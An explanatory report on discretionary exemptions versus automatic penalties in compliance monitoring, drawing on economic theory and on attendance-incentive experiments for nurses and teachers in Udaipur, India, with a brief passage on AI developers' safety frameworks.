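# Discretionary exemptions and automatic enforcement in compliance monitoring

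## What exemptions and automatic consequences are

A compliance monitoring regime consists of a rule, a way of recording whether people or organisations follow it, and a consequence for breaking it. Employers run such regimes for working hours, environmental agencies for factory emissions, welfare offices for claimants' earnings, and safety regulators for reactors and spacecraft. The consequence may be docked pay, a fine, a debt notice or an order to stop work.

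Regimes differ in how much discretion they give the person reviewing a compliance record. In some, a manager or official may hear an explanation and grant an exemption, or waiver, so that the usual consequence does not follow even though the breach is on record or the requirement remains unmet. In others, the consequence is automatic and follows from the record without anyone deciding to apply it. Both designs have attractions. An official with the power to excuse can spare a nurse who missed work because a flood cut the road, but can also spare one who is a friend or who complains loudly enough.

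### The four steps of a regime

A clinic might require staff to arrive by nine o'clock and dock a day's pay from anyone who is late more than five times in a month. The rule has an effect only if someone or something observes the arrivals, someone records them, someone classifies each entry as late or not late and counts the late ones, and someone applies the consequence by deducting the pay. The trigger is the recorded fact that is supposed to set off the consequence, here the sixth late arrival.

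Human judgement can enter at every step. A supervisor who observes arrivals in person chooses which mornings to stand at the door, and may record an arrival at ten past nine as nine o'clock. A time clock narrows that choice, but somebody still has to decide what to enter when the clock is broken. Classification can also require judgement, as when a nurse spends the morning at a vaccination camp and the rule does not define "at work". The deduction may depend on whether a clerk remembers to send a list to the payroll office.

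Targeting discretion is the freedom to choose whom to inspect, which affects which breaches come to light. It should be kept separate from the power to excuse, which affects what happens once a breach is recorded. A regime can have a great deal of one and none of the other. An agency with ten inspectors and a thousand factories cannot visit them all, so someone must choose, and local knowledge may make the choice a good one, as it did for pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

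A consequence is automatic if the penalty takes effect when nobody in the office does anything, and a waiver, if the regime allows one, takes a deliberate act. If a manager must first approve each penalty, the consequence is not automatic, because inaction leads to leniency. Automatic consequences don't require computers. A contract under which a bonus lapses at the sixth late arrival can operate automatically with only a paper register, whereas software that prints a list of offenders for a manager to deal with as he sees fit does not make the penalty automatic.

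### Four ways a consequence can fail to follow

Suppose a member of the clinic's staff has been late six times and loses no pay, although the monitoring worked and the office received the facts. This can happen in four ways. Writers on enforcement have no shared vocabulary for them, and the division below is this report's own.

| Route | What happens at the clinic | What an auditor would later find |
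|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The manager accepts a bus strike as the reason for two late arrivals | The late arrivals, and a decision to excuse them |
| Reclassification | The manager enters two of the mornings as "off-site duty" | Four late arrivals, and no sign of a problem |
| Non-execution | Nobody tells the payroll office | Six late arrivals, no excuse and no deduction |
| Amendment | The clinic moves the start of the day to half past nine | A new rule, under which the same conduct is allowed |

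The differences matter most to anyone assessing whether a regime works. An auditor can count exemptions, read the reasons for them and ask why one manager grants ten times as many as another. Reclassification is harder to detect because it improves the figures. The clinic's lateness rate falls, and a reader of the monthly report would conclude that staff had become more punctual. Non-execution is easy to detect, but only if someone compares the list of breaches with the list of deductions.

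Amendment is the most respectable of the four because it happens in the open and applies to everybody. It may also be the right response. If nearly all latecomers have the same good reason, the clinic has probably set the wrong hour. Amendment becomes suspect when a party rewrites the rule shortly before it would suffer the consequence itself. The change then works as a waiver that nobody has to justify case by case.

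These routes can also substitute for one another. A manager who can no longer excuse lateness but still fills in the timesheet can get the same result by reclassifying the late time. A regime that reports no exemptions may therefore be strict, or it may be lenient in ways that are harder to count.

### Why let anyone excuse a breach

The argument for waivers starts from the fact that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every good reason for breaking it. Legal scholars discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, knowing the facts of the case.

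The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement depends partly on effort. Working out in advance how to treat a situation takes effort once, while working it out afterwards takes effort every time the situation arises and burdens people who must guess what the official will decide. A rule therefore suits common situations. A clinic that deals with hundreds of late buses a year should settle in advance whether a late bus counts as an excuse. For something that happens once in a decade, it takes less effort to wait and decide if it happens. The good excuses that a rule's drafters overlooked are mostly rare, which is why so many regimes combine a firm rule with a small power to depart from it.

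Kaplow also separated the question of timing from the question of detail, which matters for waivers. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, so they can address the common criticism that rules are overinclusive, meaning that they catch harmless conduct. The clinic's rule could state that lateness does not count if it is caused by illness with a doctor's certificate, jury service or a road closure announced by the police. A clerk would then look for the certificate without having to use judgment. Exemptions listed in advance are closer to an automatic consequence than to a manager's open-ended power to be reasonable, though both are called "exemptions".

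Certainty has its own value. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to act in line with a rule announced beforehand than with a standard defined only after they have acted, because they can more easily find out what the rule requires. An employee who does not know whether the manager will accept a sick child as an excuse cannot plan around the decision.

### Why the power to excuse weakens a rule beforehand

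The classic argument on the other side comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always makes the best decision available at the moment can end up with a worse result than one that binds itself to a rule. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Their plainest example concerns a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, the sensible choice is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the cost. People would not live on the plain if they believed the government would never build the levees, but they can see that it will, because protection will be the better choice by then. So unless a law forbids building, people build houses and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees, which is the outcome everybody wanted to avoid, even though each decision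 was reasonable when it was made.

The problem with discretion arises even when the government is competent and honest. Kydland and Prescott assumed policymakers who know the effects of their actions and pursue an agreed social goal, and they denied that the case against discretion rests on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that this is surprising. Complaints about government are easy to explain under a greedy despot or when citizens have conflicting aims, but the problem arises even when all households are identical.

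A version with two periods shows where the trouble lies. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and people choose actions x₁ and x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those actions respond to policy, and S measures how well society does. People choose x₁ with the later policy π₂ already in mind. When the second period arrives, though, x₁ lies in the past, and a government with discretion treats it as fixed. It picks π₂ so that

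(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting the sum to zero:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor in front of the bracket is the effect of the later policy on earlier conduct. The bracket is the value to society of that change in conduct, both directly and through its effect on x₂. A policymaker with discretion leaves out the whole term when choosing the later policy.

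The same reasoning applies to waivers as to levees. Let π₂ be the decision whether to excuse an absence, and x₁ the earlier decision whether to come to work. By the time the manager hears the excuse, the absence has happened and the patients have gone home. Docking the nurse's pay will not bring them back, and it will hurt the nurse and make the manager's week unpleasant. There is often a good case for leniency when the absence is considered alone. But the manager cannot see from a single case how knowing the usual outcome affected all the staff who were deciding whether to come in. Pressure from the nurse or the nurse's union makes leniency even more likely, but the argument holds without it.

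Discretion does no damage if expected leniency does not change anyone's earlier behaviour, because the extra term is then zero. An excuse that people can neither arrange nor fake, such as a flood, comes close to meeting this condition. A claim of illness meets it much less well because it is easier to fake.

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a plain-language primer, applies the same idea to monetary policy, bank regulation and taxation. Bank rescues have much the same structure as the levee example. A government may promise not to rescue failing banks, but when a large one is about to collapse, a rescue looks cheaper than letting it fail. Bankers who expect the rescue take larger risks.

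As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott proposed rules simple enough that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. This delay guards against amendments as well as waivers, because a rule-maker who wants relief today gains nothing from a change that starts in two years. The exception for emergencies is harder to assess, because it seems unavoidable but also gives someone the power to declare an emergency.

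A party can commit in advance to do different things in different circumstances, so the clinic's written list of excuses is compatible with the argument. A manager who faces the same staff every month also has some reason to refuse a sympathetic case in order to protect future attendance. Repeated dealings may therefore provide some of the discipline of a binding rule, though probably less where managers change posts often or do not answer for the results.

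### When supervisor and supervised are on the same side

So far the official has been honest. The economist Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which models an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as an owner or a ministry, hires a supervisor to gather information about the agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence, which he can suppress but cannot invent. If the evidence would harm the agent, the agent has a reason to offer the supervisor something to suppress it, and the principal must then make honest reporting worth more to the supervisor than that offer. The offer may be money, but it may also be favours, a quiet life or the goodwill of people the supervisor sees every day.

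Later, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished an agreement to misrepresent what supervision found from an agreement in which the supervisor stops monitoring in return for a transfer. In terms of the four steps, the first corrupts the record or its classification, while the second prevents observation. In their analysis, the principal can disregard the danger of the second where monitoring is likely to yield information at low cost.

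The power to grant waivers gives supervisors a convenient additional way to collude with the people they monitor. Falsifying a register is risky because someone may prove the entry untrue, whereas accepting a weak excuse is merely an exercise of judgement. Waivers are therefore especially worrying when the person who grants them lives and works among those who ask. But abolishing them carries a risk too, because a colluding pair may falsify the register instead.

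### A simple test for waivers

A small calculation brings these considerations together. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any actual regime.

Take a set of breaches that the monitoring has flagged. Let g be the share with a good excuse. An official who hears the excuses accepts good ones with probability a and bad ones with probability b. Punishing someone who had a good excuse does harm L1, and letting off someone who had a bad one does harm L2. (An error in the record can go into the sum as a good excuse, since the person does not deserve the penalty in that case either.)

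A rule with no exceptions punishes everyone, so its cost for each flagged breach is g·L1. With waivers, the official still wrongly punishes some people, at a cost of g·(1−a)·L1, and wrongly excuses others, at a cost of (1−g)·b·L2. Waivers do better when the total is smaller, which reduces to

g·a·L1 > (1−g)·b·L2.

On the left is the harm that waivers prevent, and on the right the harm that they introduce.

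Suppose there are 100 flagged breaches and g = 0.2, so 20 people have a good excuse and 80 do not. Let L1 = 3 and L2 = 1, so punishing someone with a good excuse is three times as bad as excusing someone without one. If the official accepts 90% of good excuses (a = 0.9), he spares 18 of the 20, for a gain of 54. If he accepts only 10% of bad excuses (b = 0.1), he wrongly excuses eight people, for a loss of 8, and waivers are well worth having. If he accepts 80% of bad excuses (b = 0.8), he wrongly excuses 64 people, for a loss of 64, and the clinic would have done better with no exceptions. The two designs break even at b = 0.675.

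An official can accept up to two-thirds of bad excuses before the power to excuse does more harm than good. The limit is this high because punishing someone who deserves an excuse is given a weight of 3. With equal weights, the limit falls to 22.5%. People who disagree about waivers may therefore agree on every fact about the official and differ only over how bad it is to punish someone unfairly.

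By this test, stricter proof can also reduce the net benefit. Suppose the clinic demands documents for every excuse. This lowers b from 0.1 to 0.02, but many honest people cannot produce the documents, so a falls to 0.5. The gain is now 30 and the loss 1.6, so the net benefit drops from 46 to about 28, even though hardly anyone cheats. Hearings also take time. If each of the 100 cases takes up time worth 0.46 units, the original net benefit of 46 disappears.

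The most serious omission is deterrence. The calculation starts from breaches that have already happened, which is the standpoint Kydland and Prescott warned against. Under a strict rule, someone without a good excuse who is certain to be found out expects the full penalty. When b = 0.8, the expected penalty falls to a fifth of that, and the same person may well decide to stay in bed for the morning. The formula also leaves out the harm done by the additional breaches, such as patients finding the clinic locked.

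The values of g and b also change over time. People learn which explanations the office accepts and offer those, so bad excuses come to resemble good ones. Suppose that leniency leads to another 100 breaches, none of them with a good excuse. The share g falls to 0.1, and the break-even value of b falls from 0.675 to 0.3. An official who accepts half of all bad excuses would have passed the test at the beginning but would fail it now, without having become more lenient. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) reported that in a monitoring scheme for government nurses in India, the number of "exempt days" kept increasing until the scheme had no effect. Good results in the first months of a regime are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in its second year.

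### Safety frameworks for AI

Companies that build advanced AI systems have written compliance regimes for themselves, called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, each have one. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Such abilities include breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological weapon. The four steps apply here too. Testers observe what a model can do, the company records the results, someone decides whether they show that the model has crossed a threshold, and the company then adds the safeguards or holds the model back. The main difference from the clinic is that the consequence falls on the organisation that wrote the rule, which usually also classifies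 the evidence and can amend the text. A framework may also contain an escape clause, a provision written in advance that lets the company lower its own commitments in stated circumstances, such as a competitor going ahead without comparable safeguards.

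## Nurses in Udaipur and the growth of exempt days

A scheme to monitor the attendance of government nurses began in February 2006 in Udaipur, a district of the Indian state of Rajasthan, and the number of exempt days kept increasing. Machines recorded attendance, the district announced the penalties beforehand, and researchers independently checked whether the nurses were at work. These sources show, month by month, how the scheme lost its effect while its rules stayed the same.

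The nurses worked in subcentres, the lowest tier of India's public health system, which offer first aid, care before and after childbirth and treatment for malaria. Most of the subcentres in the study had only one nurse, so they were likely to be locked when she was away. *Improving Healthcare Delivery in India* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2021) describes a survey from 2002 and 2003 in which local people made unannounced weekly visits to the public health facilities serving 100 hamlets in the district. The visitors found the subcentres closed 56% of the time during opening hours, and the nurse was at work elsewhere in her area in only 12% of cases. The closures followed no weekly pattern that a patient could have learned.

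Seva Mandir, a local charity, had halved teacher absence in its own schools with cameras and pay tied to attendance. In 2004 it began talks with the government about a similar arrangement for nurses.

### How the scheme worked

The agreement led to two experiments. The first took place in subcentres that had a second nurse on a yearly contract alongside the tenured one. Seva Mandir monitored the contract nurse three days a week in 16 randomly selected centres, with 12 others as a comparison group. The second covered tenured nurses who worked alone. In January 2006 the district ordered every nurse to spend Mondays at her centre, with no meetings or field visits. Seva Mandir then monitored Mondays in 33 randomly selected single-nurse centres and left 39 unmonitored. Because the Monday order applied to both groups, a difference between them would reflect the monitoring and penalties, not the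 order.

Each monitored centre had a password-protected machine, locked in a case, that stamped the time and date. The nurse had to sign and stamp a wall-mounted register at 9 a.m., between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m.

In February 2006 the district's Chief Medical Health Officer, who ran the local health administration, announced the penalties. A nurse absent on more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose a day's pay for each recorded absence. After a second such month she would face suspension from government service. The rule was lenient, since a nurse could miss half of her monitored days every month and lose nothing.

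A nurse who had a good reason for not stamping could write it in the register. Public holidays, official meetings, surveys and immunisation work all qualified. A day missed for one of these reasons was an "exempt day" and counted as a day present. Her supervisor at the primary health centre, the next tier up, had to verify the claim. If the machine failed, the nurse had 24 hours to telephone the charity, and her days were recorded under a separate heading until someone repaired it.

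At the start of each month Seva Mandir collected the registers, counted the absences and prepared a summary for the Chief Medical Health Officer. The detailed logs went to the primary health centres, which paid the nurses' salaries. As Banerjee and colleagues pointed out, only these centres knew whether an exempt day was genuine. The charity therefore monitored and recorded attendance, but the health administration decided which absences were exempt and whether to fine the nurse. If a supervisor did nothing, the nurse kept her full pay, because the fine was not automatic.

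### What the unannounced visits found

To judge whether the scheme worked, the researchers sent field officers to the subcentres unannounced instead of relying on the registers. The officers noted whether the nurse was there, counted the patients and took a photograph stamped with the time and date. The table gives Banerjee and colleagues' main results from these visits. The standard error indicates how far chance alone might move an estimate, and researchers usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they rule chance out. The researchers also adjusted the differences for the day of the week, so a difference does not always equal the gap between the two columns before it.

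| Centres, days and period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-nurse, Mondays, May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% | 27.9 (14.8) |
| Single-nurse, Mondays, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% | 2.9 (10.5) |
| Single-nurse, Mondays, whole period | 54.1% | 39.4% | 14.7 (7.3) |
| Two-nurse, all days, May to October 2006 | not given | not given | 10.1 (9.1) |
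| Two-nurse, all days, November 2006 to June 2007 | not given | not given | 13.3 (6.9) |
| Two-nurse, all days, whole period | 47.3% | 32.4% | 13.7 (6.6) |
| Two-nurse, monitored days, whole period | 52.2% | 34.2% | 14.2 (11.1) |

In the single-nurse centres, monitored nurses were present about twice as often as the others during the first six months. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. The difference of 27.9 percentage points is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the 5% significance level reported in the paper. Field officers also made no unannounced visits to comparison centres before 1 September 2006 and very few that month, so the 30% figure for those centres comes mainly from visits in October.

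The decline is easier to establish because it also appears within the monitored group, whose presence on Mondays fell from 60% in October 2006 to about 25% in July 2007. By then the comparison nurses were attending more often, at about 35%. Between the two periods in the table, the monitored group's attendance fell by 16 points, while the comparison group's rose by 13. The gap therefore closed almost half because nurses outside the scheme attended more, and nobody has explained why they did. The small number of early visits may have made their initial attendance look worse than it was.

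On unmonitored days, the monitored nurses were present more often than the comparison nurses, by 23 points in the first period and 8 points in the second. They therefore did not offset their Monday attendance by staying away on other days. While the penalties were enforced, they seem to have improved attendance on unmonitored days too.

For contract nurses in the two-nurse centres, by contrast, the estimated effect was slightly larger in the second period than in the first, and it reached zero only towards the end. Yet the monitored nurses' attendance on monitored days fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007. The gap lasted longer because attendance among the comparison nurses also fell, from 40% to 20% by January 2007, before recovering to just above 30%. Part of that recovery may be seasonal.

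With only 28 such centres, the estimates are imprecise. The effect on monitored days over the whole period, 14.2 points, is only slightly larger than its standard error. The paper's breakdown of monitored days by period appears to contain a misprint, since it lists 254 visits for the first six months but 217 for the entire study, so the figures for all days are more reliable. Banerjee and Duflo later wrote, using data from the full experiment, that the effect vanished after six months and in some cases turned negative. That summary fits the single-nurse centres better than the two-nurse figures in the original table.

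Better attendance by nurses did not bring more patients to an open subcentre. An open centre had between 0.46 and 0.9 patients at a typical moment, compared with two or three in the earlier survey, and neither experiment found a significant difference between monitored and comparison centres. These counts cover only the times when a centre was open, so a centre that opened twice as often could have treated more people in total even if its count stayed the same. But there was no sign that villagers had noticed the improvement and started to come, even though the communities had been told about it. They may have given up on the public system, needed more time to change their habits, or not wanted the kind of care that the nurses provided.

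### What the official records showed

The unannounced visits show that attendance fell, but not why the fines failed to prevent it. To find out why, Banerjee and colleagues used the registers, which held the official account of each monitored day. In February 2006, the contract nurses' days divided roughly as follows.

| Official status of the day | Share of monitored days, February 2006 |
|---|---|
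| Present for the full day | 50% |
| Present for half the day | 5% |
| Absent | almost 20% |
| Exempt | 17% |
| On casual leave | 5% |
| Machine problem | 3% |

Over the following months the share of days recorded as present fell, as it did in the unannounced visits. The share recorded as absent did not rise by a similar amount, because more days were recorded as exempt or as machine problems. Health centres had deducted pay at the start of the scheme, but in the later months very few nurses were penalised, although many more were staying away.

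The same thing happened in the single-nurse centres, where it is harder to excuse. The order of January 2006 had cleared Mondays of meetings and field visits, so a nurse should not have been doing "survey work" on a Monday. The administration could have rejected many claims from these centres by checking the date, without finding out whether the survey had taken place.

The reasons in the registers changed too. The increase in exempt days came from surveys, immunisation work and other field activities that nobody could check. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that nurses were not reporting more official meetings, which leave a trace elsewhere. Some nurses also began to cite "case mobilization", a euphemism for encouraging people to undergo sterilisation, although the head of the district health administration had ruled out that excuse.

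This is strong circumstantial evidence that many exempt days were false, but not proof. The field officers did not look for nurses elsewhere on monitored days, so they could not tell whether an absent nurse was vaccinating children or at home. The researchers asked the administration for its own figures on exempt days to compare with the nurses' claims, but the district office kept no such list and the primary health centres refused to share theirs. Without those lists, outsiders could not estimate what share of the excuses were valid, so they could not judge whether the waivers were worth having.

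Banerjee and colleagues considered two possibilities: supervisors sent nurses on unmonitored fieldwork knowing that they would stay at home, or nurses invented the fieldwork and supervisors did not challenge it. They regarded the two as essentially equivalent, which is true for patients, but the two differ somewhat for an auditor. In the first case, the supervisor decides to excuse the nurse and could be asked to defend that decision. The second is closer to reclassification, because an ordinary absence is recorded as work without anyone deciding to excuse it.

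Nurses could also escape monitoring without a supervisor's help. A nurse whose machine broke did not have to stamp until she had a working one. She could get one only by meeting Seva Mandir's staff at the subcentre, so she was exempt for as long as she stayed away. Seva Mandir found that it took longer and longer to locate nurses who had reported a fault. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall, and nurses had told the charity outright that they would do this.

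The scheme's weakness was that a day without a working machine did not count as an absence, so nurses benefited when a machine broke and had no reason to help get it fixed. By contrast, Innovations for Poverty Action reported that teachers in the charity's camera scheme received credit for the first day of a malfunction. From September 2007, Seva Mandir required nurses to leave a broken machine at a nearby office and collect it within three days. The change came too late to affect any of the results above.

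### How a few exemptions cancelled a whole fine

Because the fine applied only above a threshold, an exemption could save a nurse more than one day's pay. For example, a contract nurse with 12 monitored days in a month would be fined only if she was absent on more than six of them. With seven absences, she would lose seven days' pay. If her supervisor relabeled two of those days as exempt, the count would fall to five and she would lose nothing.

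A single entry would have been enough, since six absences out of 12 are exactly half and the fine applies only above half. If A is the number of absences on the record, the fine is A days' pay when A is greater than 6, and zero otherwise. Cancelling a fine takes A − 6 exemptions, so each exemption saves an average of A/(A − 6) days' pay.

| Absences in 12 monitored days | Fine without exemptions | Exemptions needed to cancel it | Average saving per exemption |
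|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 days' pay | 1 | 7 days' pay |
| 8 | 8 days' pay | 2 | 4 days' pay |
| 9 | 9 days' pay | 3 | 3 days' pay |
| 10 | 10 days' pay | 4 | 2.5 days' pay |
| 12 | 12 days' pay | 6 | 2 days' pay |

If the rule had instead deducted a day's pay for every absence, each exemption would have saved one day's pay. The nurse with seven absences and two exemptions would still have lost five days' pay, and a supervisor who wanted to protect her full pay would have had to excuse all seven absences.

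The calculation suggests that few exemptions were needed to cancel a fine at the attendance rates the field officers observed. In July 2007 the monitored contract nurses were present on about 30% of their monitored days, or roughly four days in 12. A nurse at that average would have been absent for eight days, and two exemptions would have spared her the fine. The share of exempt days was already 17%, or about two days in 12, in February 2006, before it began to grow. Some nurses still lost pay at that time, presumably because exemptions and absences were unevenly spread. At single-nurse centres, one exemption could be enough. In a month with four Mondays, three absences trigger the fine, and exempting one of them reduces the count to two and cancels it.

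The registers could therefore still show many unexcused absences while hardly anyone was fined. According to *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from J-PAL, the study authors' research centre, administrators "excused all absences". The records do not support this, as the share of days marked absent stayed about the same. Officials only had to excuse enough absences to keep each nurse's rate of unexcused absence at or below half.

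The threat of suspension made exemptions even more valuable. For a nurse who had already exceeded the limit once, relabelling one day as exempt could determine whether she kept her post. Her supervisor would also have had reason to avoid a suspension, since it could leave a subcentre with no nurse.

There was still a sensible case for the threshold. A nurse who fell ill for a few days, or whose entry was wrong once or twice, would normally stay under it without having to explain herself. The rule therefore already allowed for a good deal of ordinary misfortune, and the exemptions added to that allowance.

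### Why officials let the nurses off

Banerjee and colleagues began their explanation with the fact that the officials who ran the scheme had not asked for it. The idea of penalties came from the collector, who headed the district administration but was not in charge of applying them. The Chief Medical Health Officer and the doctors at the primary health centres probably could not refuse him, but the nurses pressed them to get rid of the penalties. Openly asking to cancel the scheme would have been embarrassing, because it required nurses to come to work only half of the time. Accepting more exempt days satisfied the nurses, complied with the collector's orders on paper, and gave him no grounds for disciplining anyone.

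This is an inference from the officials' situation, not something they admitted, and Banerjee and Duflo later introduced it as "one possibility". A more innocent account, in line with Kydland and Prescott's argument, is that each supervisor meant well and accepted one plausible excuse at a time. It is hard to believe that this fully explains what happened in Udaipur, because Seva Mandir sent the Chief Medical Health Officer data and graphs showing the growth in exempt days, so the administration knew about the trend and did not act on it.

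Udaipur also differs from Tirole's model of collusion, in which the supervisor protects the agent by suppressing evidence. An outside organisation collected the time stamps in Udaipur, so supervisors could not tamper with them. Supervisors could still protect nurses because they decided whether a missing stamp counted as an absence or an exempt day. More accurate machines would not have solved that problem, and a later attendance scheme in the state of Karnataka tried to restrict the exemptions themselves.

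The experiment does not establish J-PAL's broad lesson that supervisors with "any discretion" over incentives will quickly undermine them from the inside. The random draw determined which centres had monitoring and penalties, but every monitored centre also had exemptions, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. Supervisors had the same discretion during the first six months, when attendance in the single-nurse centres was about twice as high as in the comparison group. Officials and nurses later changed how they used it. Broken machines also contributed to the decline, and the published figures do not separate their effect from that of exempt days.

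The collapse is also weaker evidence than the number of centres suggests. The 49 monitored centres provide many observations of how nurses respond to a fine, but only one of a health administration ceasing to enforce the rule, because they all answered to the same district administration. The places were not typical even of Udaipur. Banerjee and Duflo noted that the original survey sampled only villages where Seva Mandir worked, which tended to be poorer and to have larger tribal populations than the rest of the district. A health administration under a more persistent collector, or with patients who complained, might have behaved differently.

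Patients in Udaipur had few ways to complain and little reason to. Local governments had almost no power over the health administration, so a village that wanted its nurse back would have had to go through its state assembly representative, who had many other villages and demands to deal with. Households spent about 7% of their budgets on health, but mostly on private doctors and traditional healers. Many villagers also mistrusted the nurses because they suspected them of being interested only in sterilisation. A family that had switched to the subcentre in the summer of 2006 would have found it closed again within a year. The nurses saw few patients even when they sat in the centre all day, and Banerjee and colleagues thought it easy to understand why they felt justified in resisting attempts to make them come.

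## Attendance pay for teachers in India and Kenya

More than two years before the nurse scheme, Seva Mandir began paying teachers at its own schools in the same district according to photographs that showed when they were at work. Unlike in the nurse scheme, attendance stayed higher for years. In Kenya, another organisation let head teachers record who had earned a prize for attendance, and absence did not fall. Many readers have concluded that supervisors should have no discretion over such rewards, although the two schemes differed in several other ways and the Kenyan head teachers did something other than excuse absences.

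### Pay by photograph

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) evaluated the Indian scheme. The charity Seva Mandir ran about 150 informal schools in remote villages, each with about 20 pupils and one local teacher. If the teacher was absent, the school closed. Seva Mandir scolded frequently absent teachers at staff meetings and threatened to dismiss them, but dismissed nobody during the study.

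Seva Mandir chose 120 schools and randomly assigned half of them to the new scheme. Seven closed before the teachers heard about it, which left 57 schools with cameras and 56 for comparison. From September 2003, a pupil in each camera school photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, with a camera that stamped the date and time. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

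Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23 at the time. In the camera schools, monthly pay in rupees depended on d, the number of days credited:

pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10).

| Days credited in the month | Calculation | Pay in a camera school | Pay in a comparison school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 + 50 × 0 | 500 rupees | 1,000 rupees |
| 15 | 500 + 50 × 5 | 750 rupees | 1,000 rupees |
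| 20 | 500 + 50 × 10 | 1,000 rupees | 1,000 rupees |
| 26 | 500 + 50 × 16 | 1,300 rupees | 1,000 rupees |

A teacher credited with ten or more days earned 50 rupees for each day, so 20 days earned the ordinary salary of 1,000 rupees. Seva Mandir set a floor of 500 rupees because of ethical and political concerns about larger deductions.

*Addressing Absence* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2006) reports that average pay was almost the same in the two groups, so the charity got more teaching without a larger salary bill. But the monitoring cost 5,379 rupees per teacher per year, more than five months of the ordinary salary, according to J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*. Most of that went on film, batteries and developing.

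The formula differed from the nurses' fine in two ways. Above ten days, each extra day added 50 rupees, so one favourable entry could not save a whole month's pay. The default was also the reverse, because a teacher without valid photographs did not earn that day's 50 rupees.

### Legitimate absences and leeway

Supervisors could not excuse absences under the scheme, but its designers built considerable leeway into the rule. Holidays and training days, about three a month, counted automatically as days worked. The school day lasted six hours, but the rule required only five. Before the scheme began, visitors had found about 17 children in an open school, so the minimum of eight allowed for low attendance. A teacher whose camera broke still got credit for the day if he telephoned within 48 hours.

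Days missed through illness did not count as days worked. Duflo and colleagues give the example of a teacher who is ill for most of the month and receives the minimum of 500 rupees, however hard he works in the last week. Shorter illnesses had a fairly small effect on pay. In a month with 26 countable days, a teacher could miss six for any reason and still earn the ordinary salary of 1,000 rupees, and one who missed only three days through illness would earn 1,150. Penalising teachers with a good excuse therefore did little harm in most cases, which weakens the argument for waivers. The harm was considerable for anyone with a long illness, who could lose half the ordinary salary.

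Teachers accepted the principle of the scheme, but many complained that the rules were inflexible. A teacher who had been at school for four hours and 55 minutes got nothing for the day. The photographs and unannounced visits agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days when the researchers could compare them. On another 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not earn the teacher credit, often because they were less than five hours apart. Many of those were presumably short days, which the charity wanted to discourage, but some may have been near misses that a sensible supervisor would have let pass.

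Cheating was less common. On 7% of the days, the visitor found the school closed even though the photographs were valid. In just over half of these cases, the teacher had left in the middle of the day and returned for the closing picture. The other cases were due to missing times or visits after school hours.

Some teachers also benefited from being unable to have absences excused. They reported that neighbours had become less likely to burden them with other duties once everyone knew that teachers lost money when they were absent. A teacher whose employer might accept "village business" as a reason for absence would have found it harder to refuse such duties.

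### Effects on attendance and learning

Researchers visited every school unannounced about once a month for 30 months. On average, they found 21% of teachers absent in camera schools and 42% in comparison schools. This difference of 21 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Duflo and colleagues put absence before the scheme at 44% in their text but about 35% in their baseline data. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison because the two groups started out alike.

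Attendance improved most among the worst attenders. Almost a quarter of the comparison teachers were absent on more than half the visits, while every camera teacher was present on at least half. Attendance rose by 24 percentage points among teachers who had scored below the median on a skills test before the scheme and by 15 among those above it, and both groups reached 78%.

The visitors saw no sign that teachers paid for attendance were turning up and doing nothing. When schools were open, teachers in the camera schools were as likely to be teaching as teachers in the comparison schools. Because the camera schools opened more often, their pupils received about 30% more instruction. After about a year, those pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the children's scores were spread). That estimate is just under twice its standard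 error, but a test taken halfway through the year gave the same figure with more precision. By February 2006, 26% of pupils in the camera schools had moved to government schools, compared with 16% in the comparison schools.

The effect lasted but became smaller. Between September 2006 and September 2007, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others, so about half of the original gap remained. From December 2006, Seva Mandir paid teachers 700 rupees for 12 days or fewer and 70 rupees for each further day, which raised the pay for 20 days from 1,000 to 1,260 rupees. Every teacher earned more under the new rule, but pay still depended on the photographs. By October 2009, Seva Mandir had extended the scheme to all its schools.

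### Money or monitoring

Seva Mandir used the cameras to record which teachers were at work each day and to set their pay. Either the monitoring or the pay incentive could have raised attendance, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects directly because every school with a camera also had the pay rule. Duflo and colleagues instead relied on the pay formula, which made some days of work worth more to teachers than others.

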